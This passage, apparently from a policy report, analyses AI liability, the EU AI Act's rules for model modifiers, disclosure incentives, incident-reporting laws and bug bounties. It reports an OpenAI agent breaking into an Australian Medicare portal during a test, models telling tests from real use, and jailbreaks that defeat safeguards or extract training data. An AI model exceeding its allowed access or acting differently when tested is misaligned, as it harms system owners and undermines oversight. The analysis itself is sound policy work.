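The main drawback is the number of firms involved. Williams and colleagues estimate that there are thousands of modifiers, and Hugging Face alone reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Compliance costs would burden small firms most. Some might close, and others might ignore the law because they expected no inspection. A modifier may also be unable to comply. Retraining on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and a modifier that can use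 the model only through the developer's servers may lack the access needed to find or repair the fault.

Governments could instead make developers responsible for reducing the risk from modifications. Developers would have to screen the customers who want to retrain a model, restrict or monitor what they do, warn them which changes are dangerous and test in advance how dangerous others could make the model. Several developers already take some of these steps, so a legal duty would mainly stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The regulator would also have only a few large companies to supervise.

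But the regulator couldn't directly stop a modifier that ignored the developer's restrictions. A developer might set up a subsidiary to do the retraining that the law forbids it to do itself. No developer can foresee every modification, and many of the measures are impractical for models with public weights. Developers might also become too strict. If a developer is held responsible for what modifiers do but doesn't share their lost business, its easiest course is to forbid most modifications. Williams and colleagues warn that this would strengthen the large developers' position and could lead them to store customers' conversations for longer.

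The lightest option is voluntary guidance, combined with clearer rules on how existing liability law applies to modifiers (covered in a later section). Guidance needs no new legislation, lets governments test requirements before making them compulsory, and gives modifiers grounds to ask developers for information. It will probably have little effect on small firms that lack the time or money to follow it, and none on people who intend harm.

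Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and including modification risks in any law that binds developers. They would add direct duties only for a small group of modifiers, and only if enough harm turns out to come from modified models. In their sketch, a modifier would have to register and show that its model is acceptably safe in two situations:

- It has significantly altered the safeguards of a regulated model, intentionally or knowingly.
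- It has other reasons to believe that its changes to a regulated model could have created an unacceptable risk.

A contractor that retrains the agency's model on old e-mails would usually be exempt, but one hired to remove the model's refusals would not. Because the duty depends on what the modifier knows, a contractor that never tests its model learns nothing that would trigger it. Williams and colleagues partly address this by suggesting outward signs that regulators could use, such as a warning from the developer, a large amount of computing or a marked improvement on tasks in risky fields. A contractor that accidentally weakens safeguards in a small retraining job would show none of these signs.

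Waiting for evidence of harm is also a problem because a lack of evidence is hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modification had caused concrete harm, and they point out that a causal link is hard to prove. The scarcity could mean that modified models do little damage or that nobody can trace the damage back to them. Their plan asks governments to investigate whether harms came from modified models, but those investigations may be inconclusive without better ways to trace a model's origin.

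### How the EU decides when a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, a category roughly equivalent to foundation models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

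Anyone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

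Suppose a developer used 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train the agency's model, and the contractor uses 10²¹ to retrain it. The threshold is 2 × 10²⁴, which is 2,000 times what the contractor uses. If the contractor can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10²². That is 60 times lower, but still 33 times what the contractor uses. A developer that publishes its training compute therefore lets its modifiers use the higher threshold.

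The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the new training data. If the modifier changes a model with systemic risk, however, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* states that it takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. A modifier close to the threshold for such a model therefore has a strong incentive to stay just below it.

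The EU's threshold for modifiers is a third of the original model's training compute, and the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach it. This spares small firms paperwork, and the rule is easy to apply because most modifiers can estimate their own compute. But compute is a poor guide to misuse risk, and the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for capability. Williams and colleagues cite research in which retraining typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Most of the improvements studied, which included other techniques, raised test scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. If cost is a fair guide to compute, a modification could therefore make a model much more capable at about a thirtieth of the EU's threshold, and removing safeguards can also be cheap.

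The one-third test is a presumption, so the Commission could still find a significant change below that threshold. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A modifier that deliberately removes safeguards using little computing power might escape a provider's duties, though other laws may still apply to it. Under the narrower duties that Williams and colleagues propose, the same modifier would have to register if the original model was regulated.

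### When anyone can download the weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't close an account, tighten a filter or check who is using the model. Anthropic could start with a filter that blocked almost all biology and loosen it within two months. A developer that publishes weights with safeguards that are too loose can't correct the mistake, because people who have already downloaded the model will still have the old version. It therefore has to do nearly all its useful safety work before release, when it can test how dangerous the model might become in other hands and decide whether to publish it.

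The developer of an open-weight model may have little financial reason to test for misuse and add protections. Suppose this work costs $50,000 and would prevent $1 million of harm. A developer that hosts its own model and bears 10% of the harm saves $100,000, so it pays for the work. If the developer of an open-weight model bears only 1%, because victims rarely learn which model produced a fraudulent message, it saves $10,000 and doesn't pay for the work. Openness may also win the developer customers or weaken a rival, and neither gain depends on how safely other people use the model.

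Publishing the weights also has safety benefits. According to Williams and colleagues, modifiers with full access may be better able to find and reduce the risks from their own changes than those who retrain a model on the developer's servers. Some modifiers also find safety problems and develop fixes. Security researchers who don't qualify for Mythos 5.1 or Daybreak Red can use an open-weight model without waiting for approval.

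Open-weight models also reduce the value of other developers' filters. If half of the malicious users a hosted service blocks can do the same damage with a downloaded model, each harmful request it actually prevents costs about $100 in wrongful refusals instead of $50. A hosted developer then has less reason to be strict about fraudulent e-mails, which many models can write, than about abilities that only its own model has. A developer that publishes a model with those abilities could make its rivals' filters less worthwhile without paying for the resulting harm.

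Companies that host open-weight models could add filters, and most ordinary customers would use them. But a host that blocks 1% of honest requests may lose customers to a host that blocks none, and determined criminals can run the model on their own computers. Williams and colleagues leave open whether hosts and model-sharing sites should have legal duties. Such a duty would stop hosts from competing by removing filters, but it couldn't reach people who run models privately.

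European law favours open release for all but the most powerful models. According to the European Commission, providers of free and open-source models needn't keep technical documentation for regulators or supply it to firms that build on the model, if they don't charge for the model and they publish its weights and architecture. They must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Models with systemic risk lose the exemption, and their developers must assess and reduce serious risks even if they give the model away. For less powerful models, the exemption makes publishing the weights cheaper and leaves the developer with few duties over what others do with them.

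## Why firms withhold safety information, and what rewards disclosure

A developer decides who else learns its test results, whether it publishes a model's weights or keeps them on its own servers. The travel agency, its customers and the authorities make decisions about the chatbot without facts that someone else already has.

### What each party knows and what it risks by sharing

Besides its test results, the developer has records of what the model did during training and complaints from every firm that uses it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use. Good results before release are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be, and records of real incidents are becoming more valuable. If the developer published everything, the agency could choose a better model or add a check, but rivals, attackers and claimants would benefit too.

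Suppose the agency notices from its chat logs that the model misstates the refund rule for split bookings. Reporting this to the developer would take a day of staff time, worth $400. A fix would save $300 for each of the 200 agencies that use the model, $60,000 in all, but the agency would get only its own $300. A report would also put in writing that the agency had misinformed customers. For both reasons, it corrects its own instructions and does not report the error.

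An outside researcher may find a prompt that defeats the safeguards of several companies' models, but looking for such flaws often breaches the terms of use, so the researcher risks a closed account or a legal threat. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that independent testing organisations depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access, which gives them a strong reason not to upset a developer. Former employees of the developers founded many of the leading testing organisations, and Ramakrishnan thinks it reasonable to suppose that many of these founders still hold shares in their old firms.

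Employees know things that test reports leave out, such as whether managers shortened the testing to meet a launch date. Those who speak out risk their jobs and sometimes their shares in the company. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had told departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

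### Why silence should count against a firm

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out an argument for leaving disclosure to the market. If buyers know that a seller has the facts about its product, they will assume the worst when it keeps quiet, so every seller except the one with the worst product gains by disclosing them.

Suppose the agency is choosing among five developers. If it knew their test results, it would pay $100,000 a year for the best model and $80,000, $60,000, $40,000 and $20,000 for the others. If all five keep quiet, it can't tell them apart and offers each the average, $60,000. The best developer therefore publishes its results and collects $100,000. The agency's offer to the other four then falls to their average, $50,000, so the second-best publishes too. This continues until only the worst is silent and the agency knows the quality of all five models.

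The argument assumes that disclosure is free and that every developer has tested its model. The table shows what happens to the same five developers when one of these assumptions fails.

| Situation | Models whose developers disclose | What the agency pays a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free and every developer has tested | All but the $20,000 model | $20,000 |
| Disclosure costs a developer $25,000 | $100,000 and $80,000 | $40,000 |
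| Half of all developers have never tested | $100,000, $80,000 and $60,000, if tested | About $51,400 |

The $25,000 could be the value of the secrets and legal protection a developer gives up by publishing. If the middle developer published, it would keep only $35,000 of its $60,000, so it prefers to stay silent and collect $40,000, as the two worse developers do.

The last case follows an idea the accounting scholar Ronald Dye published in 1985. When some developers have never tested their models, a buyer can't treat silence as proof of a bad result. By staying silent, the two worst developers can pass for ones that haven't tested, and the worst gets more than twice what its model is worth.

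The argument also assumes that the agency can trust what firms disclose, but a model may score high on a test only because its training data contained the questions. Another assumption is that buyers are suspicious enough of firms that disclose nothing. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in laboratory experiments, published in 2021 as *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player could reveal or hide a number, and the other had to guess it. Players tended to hide low numbers, but the guessers didn't lower their guesses enough when a number was hidden.

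A final problem arises only when harms fall on outsiders. The agency pays more for a model that gets refunds right, but it has little reason to pay more for one that won't help a fraudster impersonate a hotel. A developer therefore gains little by proving that its model refuses such requests.

### How much developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures what large developers disclose. It uses 100 indicators, from the sources of the training data to how the company monitors use, each with criteria for adequate disclosure. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these submitted reports on their own practices. The team collected the information on the other six, partly with AI agents whose findings people checked.

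The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Wan and colleagues substantially revised the indicators in 2025, so these changes overstate the decline if the new questions were harder. Much of the 2024 rise also came from a new procedure that let companies make information public in reports written for the index. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score had risen from 25 to 66 in two years.

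Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models, and their models' effects on the economy. They published many test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which a buyer would need to know to trust a score.

The pattern only partly fits the argument about silence. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers, who can ask questions and compare answers. Companies that sell mainly to consumers, or to both groups, disclosed less. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a high one. If buyers assumed the worst about every gap,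 the best of the five would have a reason to disclose more. With only 13 companies, though, these comparisons can't separate the effect of customer type from that of company policy. The index also measures what a company publishes, not how safe its models are.

### When a test result can become evidence

A developer's test results can also become evidence in court. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of being sued after an accident discourages developers from investigating their own models. A developer that documents a danger creates evidence that its model can cause the harm and that the developer knew. A court may then award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, on top of compensation. The developer can cite the same records to show that it took care, but it can't know in advance which use will matter more.

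In the case where half of all developers have never tested, a developer that tests earns about $68,600 on average, compared with $51,400 if it doesn't, because it can publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. Two in five results are bad, so the developer does better not to test if a bad result on file adds more than about $42,900 to its expected legal costs. A smaller legal cost is enough to deter testing if the test itself is expensive.

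Lawyers know this problem from cases about toxic substances. Ramakrishnan thinks it is worse in AI for two reasons. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods answer to regulators that can demand tests or order recalls, but the US has no comparable regime for AI development. Society also relies more on AI developers to discover risks, because so much of the expertise is inside their companies.

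Making developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless would not remove the incentive to withhold safety information. Evidence that a model caused an injury would be even more damaging, because the victim would need little else to win. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If a criminal uses a downloaded model for a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model was used, whereas a developer that hosts its model keeps logs. Publishing the weights is therefore riskier but leaves less evidence. Under a negligence rule, which punishes failure to take reasonable care, the developer at least has to consider that a jury may find the release itself careless.

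The law can also punish a developer that chooses not to learn about its model's dangers. During discovery, when each side in a US lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, claimants can find out which tests a company skipped and who objected. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges in its lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and pointed to its published results. A developer with no tests could not have given that answer. In Ramakrishnan's view, a developer that argued it had no way to reduce a known danger would invite punitive damages.

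Claimants in such cases still have to show that the missing test would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody can trace a model's reasoning. Ramakrishnan replies that US courts often accept weaker proof of causation once a claimant has shown serious carelessness. He also proposes letting juries infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone when that behaviour is clearly unacceptable, such as encouraging a suicide. Developers would then gain less by having no records. Claimants would also have less need to seek documents, although the chance of punitive damages would still give them a reason to.

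These rules only work when somebody is hurt, realises that a model was involved, and sues. They are a real threat to a developer whose chatbot harms an identifiable person, but a weak one when the losses are spread over thousands of people or haven't yet happened. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer loses a case over a harm it failed to investigate and disclose. He doubts this would be enough and concludes that developers need a legal duty to investigate, under independent supervision, before anything goes wrong.

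He relies on legal reasoning, supported by experience in other industries, and doesn't measure how lawsuits have changed any AI developer's testing. Developers evidently do test, and many publish results, but outsiders can't observe which tests they avoid.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent had been told to find information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. It got the server to run its commands without a password, then read internal files and created a small file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard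 Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

Associated Press' *Australia's prime minister criticizes OpenAI over government website security breach* (2026) reports that Australia's security agencies didn't detect the breach before OpenAI revealed it. OpenAI found it in August while reviewing past agent activity after the Hugging Face attack. It e-mailed the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, at an inbox meant for security tips from the public.

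Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents ministers later tabled in parliament. Staff first saw the e-mail about 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September and the public on 24 September.

| Period | Length | What the delay saved | What it cost |
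|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it, by 12 August | Up to 55 days | OpenAI avoided the expense of monitoring that would have caught the agent sooner | The flaw stayed open to anyone else who found it |
| From OpenAI's record to its e-mail | At least 29 days | OpenAI had time to check the facts and avoid a false alarm | The owner of the portal couldn't repair a flaw that OpenAI already knew about |
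| From the e-mail to the portal's closure | 5 days | OpenAI avoided a direct call; the agency avoided closing a service before it had confirmed the flaw | The portal stayed exposed until the evening of 15 September |

OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". That is a reasonable purpose, but the company could have sent a short warning while it continued to investigate. Marles says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when they met in early September, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Nothing in the published record shows that OpenAI waited for commercial reasons.

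The government also wanted to control the timing of the announcement. On 18 September, the security chief of the agency that runs the portal texted that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Both sides therefore could gain from a later announcement, while researchers who used the portal had no say in the decision.

The delay hurt OpenAI more than the breach did. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. The company promised a task force with independent Australian experts and help with the country's cyber defences, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*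 (2026) reports that he said OpenAI had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" and would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

OpenAI faced the hearing because it had looked for incidents, found one and reported it. If it had never reviewed the old runs, the government might still not know. The episode gives developers a reason to report faster once they have found something, but a developer that considered only the consequences might also decide to search less. Public anger alone can't correct that incentive, because people don't get angry about incidents they never hear of.

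In November, Australia announced an AI regulator and standards that would require incidents to be reported quickly, with financial penalties the government had yet to specify, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC, adds that the government's review recommended fixed reporting deadlines and a new offence of failing to prevent harm by a model. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties.

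### What it takes to make reporting pay

Protecting those who report can reduce the penalty a law needs to deter concealment. Suppose, using invented figures, that an incident costs a developer $2 million in lost business and legal trouble if it becomes public, and that outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it on their own. Silence then costs $200,000 on average, while reporting costs $2 million. A penalty for concealment, imposed only if the incident is discovered, would have to exceed $18 million to make reporting cheaper. If the law kept reports confidential and so halved the cost of reporting, the threshold would fall to $8 million. If it instead protected employees who speak up, raising the chance of discovery to 40%, the threshold would fall to $3 million.

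| What the law offers | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery if silent | Smallest penalty that makes reporting pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty only | $2 million | 10% | $18 million |
| Confidential reports | $1 million | 10% | $8 million |
| Protection for employees | $2 million | 40% | $3 million |
| Both | $1 million | 40% | $0.5 million |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines the two. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The largest developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the example, a penalty of that size is enough only if confidentiality and employee protection both work.

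New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws make silence more expensive for developers and give state officials information they can act on.

A developer can avoid these duties without lying, because both target very large harms. Ramakrishnan notes that both statutes cover crimes a model commits on its own, but California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incidents that must be reported there mostly involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises that risk. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. The deadline also runs from discovery, so a developer that doesn't search its logs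 has nothing to report. The report goes to a state office, which would not necessarily have told the Australian agency that its server was open.

SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules lower the risk for employees who report and make concealment riskier for managers. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so a developer can narrow it by giving that work to contractors or by sharing findings with fewer people. The law also can't make a rival hire someone known for reporting employers.

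The law doesn't pay employees to disclose safety information, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. At those rates, an employee would receive at most $300,000 from a $1 million penalty, which may not compensate a well-paid engineer for a lost career.

### Reports from outsiders

Outside researchers find flaws that developers have missed or chosen not to look for. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues propose three changes to the way that companies treat them:

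- Researchers would use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules on how to test.
- Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules.
- A shared system would pass each report to every company that the flaw may affect.

A developer's promise not to sue changes a researcher's incentives most. Its value depends on the developer also promising not to close the researcher's account, since a researcher without access can't study the model. Developers could weaken the promise by writing narrow rules for researchers and treating any violation as a breach of contract.

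A prompt that defeats one model often works on others. If a researcher who finds such a prompt tells only one developer, its rivals remain exposed, and the developer has no reason to warn them. A shared reporting system would help rivals, deployers and users, but the developer named in a report would bear most of the embarrassment. Developers may therefore want to see reports of other companies' flaws without contributing their own. Making access conditional on contributing would help, but a company could still report only its minor flaws.

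A publication deadline limits how long a developer can keep a reported flaw secret. Security researchers usually publish after a set period, whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. In 2023 a team including researchers from Google DeepMind found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever made it reveal passages of its training data, some with personal details. The team told OpenAI and gave it 90 days to respond before publishing.

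A bug bounty also pays the researcher, who earns money from a discovery that might otherwise bring only trouble. The developer pays less for the report than an attack would cost it, but it also decides which discoveries to pay for. When OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of the model's answers. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat the biology safeguards of its ChatGPT agent, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such an agreement keeps a dangerous prompt from criminals but also keeps customers from learning that the safeguards failed. A bounty with a publication deadline would preserve more of the public benefit, though companies would probably pay less for it.

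### What developers must tell deployers in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give firms that build on them enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. This makes it easier for the travel agency to compare suppliers. The developer loses some control over what it reveals, and can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it doesn't comply.

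The minimum information that developers must give these firms is less useful than the Act's general purpose suggests. The required list includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, size and architecture, licence, integration instructions, and information about its training data. The Act requires detailed safety test results only in the documentation that developers of the riskiest models must keep for the authorities. A developer could give the agency every item on the list without mentioning that the model had invented refund rules in the developer's own tests. The agency could argue that it needed these results to understand the model's limitations, but it would first have to suspect that they existed. The developer can also describe the limitations in general terms, such as a warning that the model "may make mistakes", or withhold some details as trade secrets.

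The agency could ask for more in its contract, including prompt notice of any incident that affects its product. A large airline might get such a clause, but a small agency that accepts standard terms has little chance. The law therefore matters most to deployers with the least bargaining power, who are also the least able to tell when a developer has left something out.

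## How liability divides the cost of harm

Suppose the developer's tests reveal a refund fault, the developer never tells the agency, and the chatbot tells a customer that she can cancel a $4,000 holiday for free. If the agency then refuses to refund her, liability law determines whether she, the agency or the developer bears the loss. It also influences what the two firms do beforehand, because a firm that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it.

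### How much care one firm takes

The economist Steven Shavell published the standard analysis of this question in 1980. A firm spends *x* on care, and an accident that does harm *h* then happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The best level of care for everyone together is the one that minimises:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Suppose wrong visa advice from the agency's chatbot could strand a tour group at a cost of $1 million, and the agency can choose among three levels of care.

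| Yearly spending on care | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $5,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 1.5% | $15,000 | $30,000 |

Spending $5,000 is best, because the next $10,000 would prevent only $5,000 of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the agency bears everything in the last column whether or not it was careless, so it spends $5,000 on care. Under negligence, it also spends $5,000 if the court treats that amount as reasonable care. It would then owe nothing, whereas spending nothing on care would cost it $50,000 on average.

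The two rules differ in who bears the remaining $20,000 of expected harm. Suppose the chatbot saves the agency $15,000 a year in wages. Under strict liability it costs the agency $25,000, so the agency shuts it down, which is the right result because the chatbot costs more than it saves. Under negligence it costs the agency only $5,000, so the agency keeps it and the customers bear the rest. Negligence can therefore make a firm careful without giving it a reason to limit how widely it uses a risky product.

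Courts also need to know more to apply negligence than strict liability. If a court mistakenly required the agency to spend $15,000 on care, the agency would comply, because falling short would cost it at least $25,000. A court may be able to see whether the agency ran its tests but not how well the developer cleaned its training data, and a firm has little reason to take care that no court will notice. Strict liability avoids these judgements, but it gives the customer less reason to check an answer, unless the court reduces her compensation when she is careless.

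### Two firms and one bill

Wrong refund advice can come from the model or from the agency's instructions, so both firms can help prevent it. Suppose it costs customers $100,000 a year. The developer can spend $30,000 on a filter that prevents $40,000 of the harm, and the agency can spend $30,000 on a check that prevents another $40,000, so both measures are worth the money.

If the law splits the cost of the harm equally, neither firm buys its safeguard, because each would spend $30,000 to save $20,000. A firm needs to bear at least 75% of the harm for its safeguard to be worth buying. If the developer bore 80%, it would buy the filter, but the deployer would not buy the check. No split would lead both firms to buy, because their shares would have to add up to at least 150%.

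The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in 1982. When the members of a team split everything they produce and nobody can observe each member's effort, no way of splitting it gives every member enough reason to make the effort that is best for the team.

A negligence standard can fix this if a court can tell which firm was careless. Suppose a firm that skips its safeguard pays for the harm and a careful firm pays nothing. If the developer has bought the filter and the agency skips the check, the agency saves $30,000 but owes customers $60,000, so it runs the check. The developer buys the filter for the same reason. When both are careful, the customers bear the remaining $20,000. Each firm can face the full cost of its own lapse because the firms' payments no longer have to add up to the harm.

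The result holds even if both firms start out careless and the court divides the harm by relative fault, meaning each firm's share of the blame. Suppose the court would put 80% on the developer and 20% on the agency. The agency would owe $20,000, less than the check costs, so it would stay careless. But the developer would owe $80,000, so it would buy the filter. The agency would then be the only careless firm and would owe $60,000, so it would run the check too.

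The incentive to run the check depends on the court recognising carelessness. If courts discovered a skipped check only 40% of the time, the agency's expected bill would fall to $24,000 and it would skip the check. Courts are more likely to miss carelessness when only the developer holds the test records, and liability can discourage a developer from creating such records.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

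A firm can't pay more than it owns, which Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of harm, and its probability is 0.01/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the developer's safety spending in billions of dollars. These figures are invented for illustration. A developer that spends nothing on safety runs a 1% risk of causing the catastrophe.

If the developer expects to pay *L* when the catastrophe happens, it minimises *x* + 0.01 × *L* / (1 + *x*). Another dollar of safety spending stops being worthwhile when (1 + *x*)² equals 0.01 × *L*, so the developer spends:

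*x* = √(0.01 × *L*) − 1

| Most the developer can pay | Safety spending | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Expected harm that nobody compensates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.1 | 0.14% | 7.1 | 0 |
| 800 | 1.8 | 0.35% | 17.7 | 14.8 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.71% | 35.4 | 33.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 1% | 50 | 49 |

A developer with assets of 800 spends about 1.8 on safety, compared with 6.1 if it could pay the full damages, and this makes the catastrophe two and a half times as likely. A developer with assets of 100 or less spends nothing, because its own expected loss is too small to justify any spending. Raising the damages a court may award doesn't help, because these developers already stand to lose everything they have.

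Negligence works better than strict liability when a developer cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose the harm would be 5,000 and a court requires safety spending of 6.1. A developer with assets of 1,500 would comply, because breaking the rule would cost it about 6.7 in safety spending and expected losses. Under strict liability, it would spend only 2.9 on safety. A developer with assets of 800 would break the negligence rule, because doing so would cost it only about 4.7. In this example, any developer that can pay at least 1,250, a quarter of the harm, would comply. The negligence rule works because a developer that takes enough care avoids liability altogether, whereas under strict liability each extra dollar of care only slightly lowers its risk of bankruptcy.

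The model leaves out the value managers place on their firm's survival and reputation, which would raise spending, and the damage the catastrophe itself would do to the firm's assets, which would lower it. It also assumes that victims can prove which AI model caused the harm.

### Making rivals cover the shortfall

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer of the most advanced models causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other such developers should cover the rest. Friedman modelled the scheme on US state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims of a bankrupt competitor. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, estimated from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

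Suppose five equally risky developers each have assets of 800, and one of them, Developer A, causes 2,000 of harm. Developer A pays 800 and its four rivals pay 300 each, so the victims receive full compensation. If the harm were 5,000, the rivals would owe 1,050 each, more than they have, and all five developers together could pay only 4,000. For comparison, Friedman cites the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A shared fund would therefore cover more of the harm from the worst disasters, but not all of it.

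The scheme doesn't directly make Developer A more careful. It still stands to lose 800, so it still spends 1.8 on safety. But its rivals now have a reason to care how safe it is. With harm of 2,000, each can expect to pay about 1.06 a year because of Developer A. If Developer A raised its spending to 3.5, the best level for a harm of that size, each of the four rivals would save about 0.39, or 1.56 in total. Developer A would be only about 0.60 worse off, after counting the reduction in its own expected loss. The rivals could offer it help worth between 0.60 and 1.56, such as safety tools or staff, and everyone would gain.

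Friedman expects developers to respond with joint safety agreements, outside audits and shared tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in models. At present, a developer that builds such a tool earns little from it because other developers can copy it. If it also had to pay for their accidents, it would gain by sharing the tool with them.

Free-riding weakens the argument, and Friedman doesn't discuss it. No single rival would pay the full 0.60, since each gains only 0.39. A rival acting alone would pay only for a smaller improvement, from 1.8 to about 2.3, and would prefer that somebody else paid. The more developers share the bill, the less each one gains by watching the others. A common inspection body with compulsory fees could solve this, and so might the mutual insurance Friedman suggests, if the premiums paid for inspections.

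Friedman answers the objection that developers will take less care if their rivals pay for part of the harm. His main safeguard is that rivals pay nothing until the responsible developer has run out of money. In the example, if they instead started paying once the harm passed 400, Developer A would cut its safety spending from 1.8 to 1.0, and its risk would rise from 0.35% to 0.5%. Friedman still sees a case for having rivals pay earlier when the failing developer is close to a safety breakthrough or when a less scrupulous buyer might acquire its assets. The developer could then repay its rivals over time, as it would a loan.

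He also argues that developers will press their competitors harder if they think shared liability is making those competitors reckless. That is plausible, but it assumes developers can tell when a competitor is being reckless. A developer would have to let competitors examine its models and test results, which it has commercial reasons to refuse.

The risk formula also has a weakness, because computing power, model size and revenue measure a developer's size rather than its care, so better safety work wouldn't reduce its share. Friedman warns that a rule based on model size can soon become outdated as smaller models gain dangerous abilities, and his formula would have the same problem.

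Competitors that meet to agree on safety tests could also collude by fixing prices or setting standards that new companies can't afford to meet. Friedman would write an antitrust exemption into the law to remove doubt about the legality of genuine safety agreements. AI executives have asked for a similar exemption, but Republican senator Josh Hawley rejected the idea at a hearing on 30 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Shared liability would also give every developer a reason to keep rivals from losing in court, so developers might share evidence about dangers with one another and hide it from victims.

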